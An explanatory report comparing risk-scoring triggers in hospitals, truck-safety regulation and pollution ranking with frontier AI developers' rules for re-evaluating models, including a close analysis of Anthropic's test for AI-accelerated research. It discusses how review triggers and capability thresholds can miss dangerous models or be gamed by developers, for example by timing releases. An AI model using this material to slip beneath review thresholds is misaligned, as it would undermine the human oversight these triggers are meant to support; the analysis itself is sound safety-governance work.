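Hospital staff use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to notice when a patient is getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians introduced it in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. A nurse records the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, except that extra oxygen gets 0 or 2. The nurse adds up the points.

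Here are two invented patients, scored with the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). One takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen level of 95% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1) and a pulse of 100 (1), so the total is 5. The other has a blood pressure of 88 (3) and is otherwise normal, so the total is 3. The responses are in the college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) and the full report on the revision, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017):

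| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help |
| 3 on any one measurement | Every hour | The patient's own medical team decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Urgent or emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

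The third row is a single-component override. Without it, the patient whose only problem is low blood pressure would stay in the 1–4 band.

The college's working group agreed the points through discussion, after looking at patient data and the ranges in existing scores. It tested the resulting score, NEWS, on 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 hospital stays. NEWS was better than all 33 rival scores at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly need intensive care within 24 hours. It also needed the fewest alerts to do so.

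NEWS scores every patient against a healthy adult, so it can give too many points to patients whose normal readings are unusual. Some people with chronic lung disease always have low oxygen levels. An oxygen saturation of 90% scores 3 points on the ordinary scale, so NEWS2 added a second scale for these patients on which 90% scores 0.

A later study of 251,266 admissions to five hospitals, *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, tested whether the revision had improved predictions. It used the c-statistic, the chance that a set of measurements followed by death scores higher than one not followed by death (0.5 is no better than guessing). Among 48,898 admissions at risk of the relevant kind of respiratory failure, the c-statistic was 0.881 for the original NEWS and 0.860 for NEWS2. Both are good results, but the change made predictions slightly worse for the patients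 it was meant to help. The second scale was also supposed to make oxygen treatment safer, which the c-statistic can't measure. An AI developer who adjusts an index for an unusual kind of model should likewise check whether the new version still detects the changes that the old one did.

A score that predicts deterioration well may still not save lives. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* cites a 2021 Cochrane review, which found that early warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths. It is hard to tell whether the scores or the responses are at fault because, as the Royal College points out, nobody can judge a score in isolation if hospitals respond to it at different speeds and with different staff.

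### Is an override worth the extra calls?

In the original NEWS, a score of 3 on any one measurement called for the same response as a total score of 5. The working group chose this rule by consensus rather than from an analysis of risk. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015), tested it on 942,887 sets of measurements from Portsmouth's hospitals. They counted a patient as caught if the rule would have led staff to call a doctor at least once in the 24 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went into intensive care.

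| Rule | Calls to doctors per day | All outcomes caught | Cardiac arrests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 307 | 96.3% | 92.4% |

The override produces 87 more calls a day and catches one more patient roughly every 11 days. That is about 1,000 extra calls for each extra patient, compared with about 74 calls per patient when the total alone triggers calls. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the extra work was out of proportion to the benefit and could tire staff of responding to alarms.

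The override looks better on the same figures if we count the missed patients it would catch. The share missed falls from 6.4% to 3.7%, so a 40% increase in calls prevents about 42% of the misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. If a call takes a doctor 15 minutes, catching one more patient takes about 250 hours, and some of the patients caught would die anyway.

The case for an override is stronger for AI, where severe harm is rarer but could affect far more people. If an override increased reviews by 40%, a developer that releases ten models a year and reviews five would do only two more reviews, which is unlikely to cause alarm fatigue.

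Hospitals also get more chances to notice a problem. Portsmouth's staff took about 21 sets of measurements per stay. When Jarvis and colleagues picked one set at random from each stay, the total alone caught only 70.5% of the sets that preceded a bad outcome, and adding the override raised this to 75.2%. A developer who tests each release once is closer to this one-set sample than to the situation in the table.

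But the Portsmouth data also show that an override can be set too low. Patients whose total of 3 came from one measurement had only about a quarter of the odds of a bad outcome compared with patients whose total was 5. Of the six measurements that can score 3, only a temperature of 35°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. Jarvis and colleagues suggested using a more extreme threshold for each measurement, perhaps the value at which the risk equals that of a total of 5.

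Our developer's 20-point override has the same weakness, because it treats a 20-point gain as equally worrying on all four cyber skills. Experts could instead set each skill's threshold at the gain that would worry them as much as a 5-point rise in the whole index.

They also suggested measuring these patients more often without calling a doctor. The Royal College cited the Portsmouth results when it revised the score, and chose an intermediate response. A single 3 still leads to hourly monitoring and a review by the patient's own team, but no longer counts as much as a total of 5. A developer could similarly rerun a test after a moderate jump on the skill it measures, and carry out a full review after a larger one.

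Nurses in the study could call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming measurement probably worried them more than several mild ones. If patients with a single 3 were treated sooner as a result, that score would look safer than it is. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop the score on which NEWS is based, and some had financial ties to the company behind the hospital's monitoring software. However, other evidence also favours totals. Te Tāhū Hauora, New Zealand's health quality commission, reviewed 42 studies of adult patients and found that totals seemed to work better than lists of single danger signs. The paper on the SEWS system reports the opposite, but attributes this partly to a lower threshold for calling the team, which would catch more patients under almost any rule.

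### Scoring trucking companies

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees more than 500,000 trucking and bus companies, far too many to investigate them all. Since 2010 it has chosen which ones to investigate using its Safety Measurement System, which draws on roadside inspections and crash reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the original method in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014).

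There were seven categories, such as unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and drivers' working hours. Each of about 800 violations had a severity weight from 1 to 10 within its category, so unlawful parking counted 1 and reckless driving counted 10. Recent violations also counted more than older ones. The FMCSA calculated a rate for each company in each category, using the last two years of data:

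Violation rate = sum of (severity weight × time weight) / exposure

Exposure was the number of inspections, again with more weight on recent ones, except for unsafe driving and crashes, where it was the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage. The FMCSA then ranked each company against others with a similar amount of data and gave it a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 was the worst. For most companies, the cut-off for action was 65 in the unsafe driving, working hours and crash categories, and 80 in maintenance, driver fitness, and drugs and alcohol.

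The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) kept each company's category scores separate, so a good score for brake maintenance couldn't offset a bad one for speeding. It classed a company as high risk if it exceeded the cut-offs in four categories, or if it scored at least 85 for unsafe driving, working hours or crashes and exceeded the cut-off in one other category. Most interventions were mild. In the 2012 fiscal year, the agency sent 24,126 warning letters and carried out 6,641 comprehensive investigations.

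#### Too little data on small companies

GAO recalculated the scores for about 315,000 companies and compared them with crashes over the next 18 months. Many companies the system labelled high risk had no crashes. Most of the rules were broken too rarely to show a strong link with an individual company's crash risk, and most companies had too few inspections for a reliable score. About 93% of them had 20 vehicles or fewer.

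Suppose two companies each have a violation in 20% of their inspections over the long run. One has had 100 inspections and the other only 5. The small company has a 26% chance of at least two violations, which would give it a rate of 40% or more, while the large company has almost no chance of a rate that high. The small company also has a 33% chance of no violations. Small companies will therefore fill both ends of a ranking, even if they are as safe as large ones. CCJ's *GAO report criticizes CSA scoring, calls for changes* reports that among companies with a score for unsafe driving, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely to exceed the cut-off.

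The FMCSA compared small companies with each other to allow for this, but their rankings could still depend mostly on luck. GAO found that scoring only companies with more data made the scores better at identifying companies that would crash. But fewer companies would then get a score, and a company without one isn't necessarily safe. The FMCSA also reaches such companies by auditing new ones and encouraging police to inspect those with little recent history.

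Another remedy is to blend each company's record with the average, as the NRC does with rare reactor events. If we add ten imaginary inspections at the average rate of 20%, a company with 2 violations in 5 inspections gets a rate of (2 + 2) / (5 + 10), or 27%. A company with 40 in 100 gets 38%, because its 100 real inspections outweigh the ten imaginary ones. An AI index has the same problem when one component comes from 5 tasks and another from 100, because a uniform override will fire mostly on the 5-task test.

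#### Why the regulator chose simpler weights

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to examine the system. Their *New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound* (2017) recommended that the FMCSA spend two years developing a model based on item response theory, which would estimate each company's safety together with the importance of each violation. According to the full report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), such a model could update the severity weights as violations became more or less common and adjust for things outside a company's control, such as differences between states.

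The FMCSA built a model but decided against using it, having found "many limitations and practical challenges", as quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), the FMCSA explains that the model was complex and could not accurately identify companies for intervention. Trucking associations supported the decision because they wanted a method they could explain to drivers. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, disagreed and proposed running the model alongside the existing system. This compromise would also be sensible for an AI developer, which could use a simple public formula to trigger reviews and a more complex model to check for cases the formula missed.

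The FMCSA instead announced a simpler version of its own system that gives every violation a weight of 1 or 2. It had found that recording whether a violation occurred mattered more than giving each one a customised weight. Several trade associations objected that two levels were too few to separate serious violations from minor ones. In the FMCSA's analysis, companies selected using the 1-or-2 weights had 6.95 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally.

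With all the planned changes, the selected companies had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 10% more than those selected by the existing method, whose rate was therefore about 7.1. If the analyses are comparable, the simpler weights had little effect on accuracy, and the other changes produced the improvement. This fits Dawes's results for equal weights, with the same caveat about comparing only two models.

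The other changes included:

- **Grouping violations.** The FMCSA combined 959 violations into 116 groups, so that an inspector who records one problem in several ways no longer makes the company look worse.
- **Different cut-offs.** A company now has to be worse than 90% of its peers on driver fitness before the FMCSA acts, because that category is less closely related to crashes.
- **Smoother percentiles.** A company's percentile could jump when it moved to a different comparison group, even if its safety hadn't changed. The new calculation avoids these jumps.
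- **Merging a sparse category.** There were too few drug and alcohol violations to identify dangerous companies, so the FMCSA moved them to unsafe driving. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, another campaign group, feared that this would dilute them.

Merging a category that has little data into a larger one reduces unreliable alerts, but it also lets a trucking company's good record on speeding offset a bad one on drugs. An AI developer with a very small test of a dangerous skill would do better to add tasks to the test, which a regulator can't do because it has to wait for violations.

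Even the improved system is a fairly weak guide to any one company, since the selected group's crash rate is only about 55% above the national rate. A company's score is good enough for deciding whether to investigate it, but would be poor grounds on its own for shutting it down. At the time of GAO's report, the FMCSA could declare a company unfit only after an on-site inspection.

### Ranking polluted sites

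The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the Hazard Ranking System since 1982 to decide which polluted sites to put on its National Priorities List. Listing a site is mainly a decision to investigate it further, as EPA's *National Priorities List (NPL)* (2014) explains. The National Academies examined the system in *EPA's Priority Setting*.

Inspectors score four ways that pollution can reach people or wildlife: groundwater, surface water, soil and air. For each pathway, they multiply together ratings for how likely a release is, how harmful and plentiful the waste is, and who or what is exposed. The pathway scores run from 0 to 100, and the total is their root mean square:

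Score = √[(groundwater² + surface water² + soil² + air²) / 4]

Squaring gives the highest pathway more influence than it would have in a plain average. EPA lists sites that score at least 28.50. A site that scores 57 on groundwater and 0 on everything else gets exactly 28.50. With a plain average, it would get 14.25, and a site with only one bad pathway could never reach the cut-off, because it would need a pathway score of 114 and the maximum is 100.

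Applying the formula to the scores doesn't solve the problem with models A and B, whose root mean squares are 38.7 and 38.2. Applying it to the changes in scores works better. If the developer counts falls as zero, B's gain of 25 points on one skill gives √(25² / 4), or 12.5. A trigger at 10 would then require a review of B. It would also require a review of a model that gained 10 points on all four skills, which a 20-point override would miss. With the test errors assumed earlier, chance alone would set off the trigger in about 0.3% of comparisons.

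#### Where 28.50 came from

EPA originally set the cut-off at 28.50 to produce a long enough list of sites. The law that set up the clean-up programme required EPA to list at least 400 sites "to the extent practicable", according to EPA's 1984 *Federal Register Notice*. EPA had scored about 700 sites by 1982, and 28.50 was low enough to include 400 of them. The National Academies found that the number had no apparent meaning as a level of risk to health or the environment.

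EPA kept the same cut-off when it revised the scoring in 1990, although a site that scored 28.50 under the new rules might not have done so under the old ones. By the time of the National Academies' study, the list had more than 1,200 sites. EPA planned no further clean-up under the federal programme for sites that scored just below the cut-off.

Some sites could be listed regardless of their score. Each state could nominate one, and a federal health advisory could also lead to a listing. By 1992, about two-thirds of states had nominated a site, while only five proposals had come from health advisories. An AI developer could similarly let an outside body choose one model a year for a full review, regardless of its index score.

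EPA also saved effort by calculating a rough score before a full inspection. It filled the gaps with pessimistic assumptions, so the rough score should be at least as high as the final one. If the rough score was still too low, EPA could drop the site without spending more. Similarly, our developer could assume a large gain on an untested skill and run the expensive test only if that gain would trigger a review.

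A scored trigger only works for risks that are part of the score. EPA's Hazard Ranking System had no component for contamination that enters buildings from the ground below until *Addition of a Subsurface Intrusion Component to the Hazard Ranking System* (2017) added one.

### Cut-offs set by review capacity

All three organisations considered how many cases they could handle. The Royal College supported its threshold of 5 for calling emergency teams by noting that about 5% of patients in a typical acute admissions area would score 5 or more. The FMCSA's percentiles select a roughly fixed share of the companies it ranks. The EPA kept the cutoff it had originally chosen to produce enough sites.

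Under a fixed threshold, if every patient on a ward gets sicker, more of them reach a score of 5 and doctors get more calls. Under a percentile cutoff, if every trucking company doubles its violation rate, the percentiles stay the same and the FMCSA selects about as many companies as before. A percentile cutoff would be a bad choice for AI models because a steady rise in dangerous capabilities would leave the number of reviews unchanged. With a fixed threshold, the rise would at least create a visible backlog, which is evidence that the developer needs more reviewers.

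A cut-off based on review capacity is reasonable if people know it was set that way. The developer should record how many reviews it expected the cut-off to trigger, and recalculate the cut-off whenever the formula or the number of reviewers changes. Otherwise, people may later treat everything below the cut-off as safe.

### Finding out what a trigger missed

Jarvis and colleagues could count missed patients because hospitals record deaths regardless of a patient's score. During the study, Portsmouth did not require staff to call a doctor when a patient scored 3 on a single measurement, so the researchers could also see what happened to most of those patients without the extra calls. The FMCSA similarly used crash reports to compare several sets of weights before choosing one.

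EPA had no such record, because contamination may take decades to cause illness, and the illness may have other causes. If a site wrongly scores below 28.50 and the federal investigation ends, EPA may never learn of the error. A developer that fully reviews only the models that set off its trigger may likewise never learn that the trigger missed a dangerous one.

A developer can learn more by fully reviewing a random sample of the models that didn't trigger a full review, and by keeping every model's component scores. If outside researchers later find a dangerous skill in a released model, the developer can check which rules would have flagged it. But learning much this way would take a long time. Portsmouth had more than 1,500 bad outcomes in 16 months, and GAO's analysis covered about 120,000 crashes. A developer with 20 releases, two of them truly more dangerous, could discover that its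 trigger had missed one of the two, but not whether another rule would catch 96% of such models instead of 94%.

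## Rules that trigger re-evaluation of AI models

AI developers have had written rules for re-evaluating their models since 2023. The earliest rules contained numbers, but most current ones use phrases such as "significantly more capable", and the developer decides what they mean.

### Early triggers based on compute and time

The first rules relied on effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and a new technique makes each unit twice as useful, effective compute rises fourfold.

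| Policy | Rise in effective compute that required new tests | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | Every three months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) |

If a developer gradually increased effective compute tenfold, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests, at 2, 4 and 8 times the starting level. The other two rules would require one round each.

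These triggers work without test scores, but new tools or more time to reason can also improve a model a lot without adding to its training compute. The time limits covered some of these improvements. Developers also had to estimate how much more efficient their own methods had become, and outsiders couldn't check those estimates.

### The rules that replaced them

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It now publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that if the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis.

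This change trigger has a sensible reference point but no numerical threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The trigger also depends on a release, so review of a model that Anthropic uses only internally is delayed until the next Risk Report.

OpenAI dropped its compute multiple in 2025. Its framework from that year requires new assessments for more capable models. It also requires one when a change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, makes the old assessment out of date. Similarly, the European railway rule requires a company to assess a significant change even if all measurements stay the same.

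Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and sets an alert threshold below each. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which led to the extra testing described earlier.

An alert threshold is a level threshold, but where it belongs depends on the speed of progress:

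Alert threshold = critical level − (expected monthly rise × months until the next tests)

If the critical level is 70, scores rise by 2 points a month and tests take place every three months, the alert threshold should be 64. If the rise doubles to 4 points a month, the threshold should drop to 58. A developer that leaves it at 64 would have only six weeks' warning, so it needs to notice when progress speeds up.

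Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 that sets two lines for each risk. A model below the yellow line can be deployed and monitored routinely. Above the yellow line, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested recent models that year, none crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Once most models have crossed the yellow line, it no longer helps identify which of them need closer review, so the laboratory would also need to measure how far each model has moved within the zone.

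### Rules in law

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define trigger points at which they run quick evaluations. They can base these trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, or changes in users' access or the model's tools. Each company chooses its own numbers.

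Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think something has materially undermined that explanation, for example if further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The fixed interval is useful because it doesn't rely on the company noticing a change.

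California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers decide what counts as substantial, but they must explain how in their published safety frameworks. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

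California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to conduct a review after a 5-point rise would be easier to enforce than a promise to conduct one after a substantial change, so companies have a reason to choose the vaguer promise.

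### Comparing a new model with a reviewed one

Most of these rules require the developer to judge whether a new model is much more capable than an old one. Developers usually do this with a relative capability assessment, in which they run the new model and a previously reviewed one on the same tests under the same conditions. If the new model does no better on anything relevant, the developer applies the conclusions of the old model's review to it, and otherwise investigates further.

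The easiest case is a model that is weaker than another on every evaluation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research, so it concluded that Sonnet 5 couldn't have crossed a threshold that Mythos 5 hadn't. Sonnet 5 would rank below Mythos 5 however those evaluations were weighted.

Claude Opus 5 was harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model compares it with Mythos 5 on six AI research tasks. These are five of them, with both models' scores on the company's general capability index:

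| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a small computing program faster | 431 times | 449 times |
| Making language-model training faster (hard version) | 8.4 times | 14.2 times |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Forecasting (error, so lower is better) | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 85.3% | 80.9% |
| General capability index | 161.3 | 162.1 |

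As with models A and B, the index is almost unchanged, even though Opus 5 achieved a 70% larger speedup on the hard training task and did worse on two others. A single-component override might well have required a closer look at the hard training task. Anthropic concluded that the two models were comparable at AI research.

Under the EU code's stricter rule, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if it scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. A low forecasting score therefore can't compensate for a higher score on training models.

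Benchmarks can also make a model look too strong. In biology, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model for this kind of research. Three runs are fairly thin evidence, but they show why a close benchmark comparison also needs a more realistic test.

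A relative assessment also inherits any mistake in the earlier review. If Anthropic's difficult judgment about Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons was wrong, a comparison with Mythos 5 could wrongly clear Opus 5 too. A developer should therefore record how close the reference model was to the threshold and do a full review if it was very close.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models. If each company accepts a little more risk because another already has, standards can decline across the industry. A re-evaluation rule avoids this if it compares a model with the developer's own last fully reviewed model.

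### Missing numbers

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

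Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds. Thresholds typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months.

Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies 10% or less for how often they would evaluate their models. Anthropic got full marks because its framework specified both a time interval and an increase in compute. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and Microsoft promised to do so at least every six months. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that was scored, so the full marks don't apply to its "significantly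 more capable" rule.

These scores measure written promises, not what companies do, and they partly depend on the scorers' judgment. A company could test its models constantly and still score badly. However, outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises only if they know what it promised.

Developers' main argument against fixed numbers is that the tests go out of date. Anthropic's AI research tasks once had clear thresholds, such as a 300-fold speedup on one task, which the company treated as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. By July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two tasks, so the results no longer showed that a model was safely below the dangerous level. The company now relies mainly on its experience of using models in daily research, and acknowledges that the basis for this judgment is "inherently difficult" to convey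 to others. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* complains more bluntly that the autonomy tests are saturated and the company is "going on vibes".

The argument supports replacing old numerical thresholds rather than having none. A developer could publish a threshold with an expiry date for each version of its tests. A change trigger is also less likely to go out of date than a fixed score, because each full review provides a new reference model. However, it still needs tests on which models can score higher.

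### Anthropic's test for accelerating progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Before the company updated it in August 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's test for the second condition was whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one.

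To measure the pace, the company introduced a new test with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It uses the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The test has four steps:

1. Plot each Anthropic model's best AECI score against its release date, leaving out models that didn't set a new record.
2. Choose a break point, which is one of the three models before the latest.
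3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the break and another to those after it.
4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A slope ratio of 1 means that progress has continued at the same pace, and 2 means that it has doubled. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

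| Break point | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the difference comes from the later slopes. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart.

The ratio therefore also depends heavily on the release date, so a company could lower it by delaying a launch. Going by the chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A line through those two points rises by 48 points a year, about three times the earlier slope. (The chart readings are approximate, so this multiple doesn't match 4.28 exactly.) If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the line would have risen by 32 points a year, only twice the earlier slope.

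The scores are uncertain too. Anthropic describes the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large, since few benchmarks are hard enough for it. If its score could be 4 points higher or lower, about the same as the interval Anthropic later gave for Mythos 5, the gain over Opus 4.6 would be anywhere from 4 to 12 points, and the ratio from 1.5 to 4.6.

Even these error bars may be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two selections share most of their benchmarks, so their results tend to be similar. For a simple average, this method gives intervals only about half as wide as they should be if the benchmarks are a random sample of all those the company might have used. The AECI is more complicated than an average but may have a similar problem.

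Anthropic checked how much the ratio moved when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Its greatest remaining concern was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller.

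The distance from the old trend line is a steadier measure. In its later card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a trend line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. By the calculation Epoch AI used for its cyber index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 about one month ahead.

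Opus 4.7 doesn't show that the jump was an error. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview's help with research to have improved it much. If leaked reports are correct that Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of models, Opus 4.7 may also be smaller than Mythos Preview. Moving to a larger class could raise the record once without speeding up later progress.

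### The review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic didn't set a slope ratio that would require a review. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use. The rule on significantly more capable models then required the published discussion. METR and Epoch AI also tested the model before its release.

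Another outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those insights. But Mythos Preview was overconfident and tested its ideas too little, and the task was unusually easy to check.

Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It accepted that progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace:

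- **Human research explained the gains.** The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI.
- **The ratio looks backward.** Any acceleration before Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and the model's own effect on research was still to come.
- **Faster work doesn't mean equally fast progress.** Staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI, but research also needs computing power for experiments.
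- **Early success stories shrank.** Some staff had credited the model with major discoveries. When Anthropic investigated, the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind.

The first reason is the most direct, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic kept the details secret. The second is correct, and it reveals a weakness in the test. A slope ratio can't show how much a new model will speed up research until later models arrive, so a developer that waits for the ratio to reach 2 will learn late that the threshold has been crossed.

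The third reason can be tested with a simple formula. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, progress depends on researchers' productivity in this way:

Progress multiplier = productivity multiplier^a

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. That implies that *a* is about 0.19. Forecasting AI Futures reports AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That implies that *a* is about 0.40, and that a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace.

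| Productivity reported by staff | Progress if *a* is 0.19 | Progress if *a* is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| 12 times (an unreleased model, autumn 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

Both estimates put Mythos Preview below the threshold, but they disagree about the later model.

The productivity figures are weak evidence. The figure for Mythos Preview came from an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from a list of options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced their answers. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February Risk Report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, and that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate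 research before it could fully automate it. The card for Mythos Preview discusses that possibility but calls it unlikely by default.

Measures of output have problems too. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure in July that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3 under the formula above.

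### What later models showed

In July 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 5 an AECI score of 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. It was the first Opus model above the old trend; Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had both been on it. Anthropic didn't regard this as a further acceleration, because Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5. Internal measures, most of them unpublished, didn't show a sustained doubling caused by AI, and staff adoption of Opus 5 didn't suggest a large jump. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold.

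This analysis shows why a trigger needs exact rules. The slope test uses only models that set a new record. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured, but the company left it out because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. That was reasonable, and including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the ratio, since a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is slower than the old trend. But the company could have specified in advance how large a gain counts as a record, instead of deciding after seeing the result.

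The estimates then rose. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later card gave a slope ratio of about 1.7.

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio is close to the lowest that Anthropic had calculated for Mythos Preview, but it is much better supported because it draws on more models.

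Some of those models were unreleased, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. With only the public models on the chart, Mythos Preview could be a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make that much less likely. A developer that calculates its index only at each release could therefore miss an acceleration already visible in its unreleased models.

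METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4 times. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI had doubled the pace.

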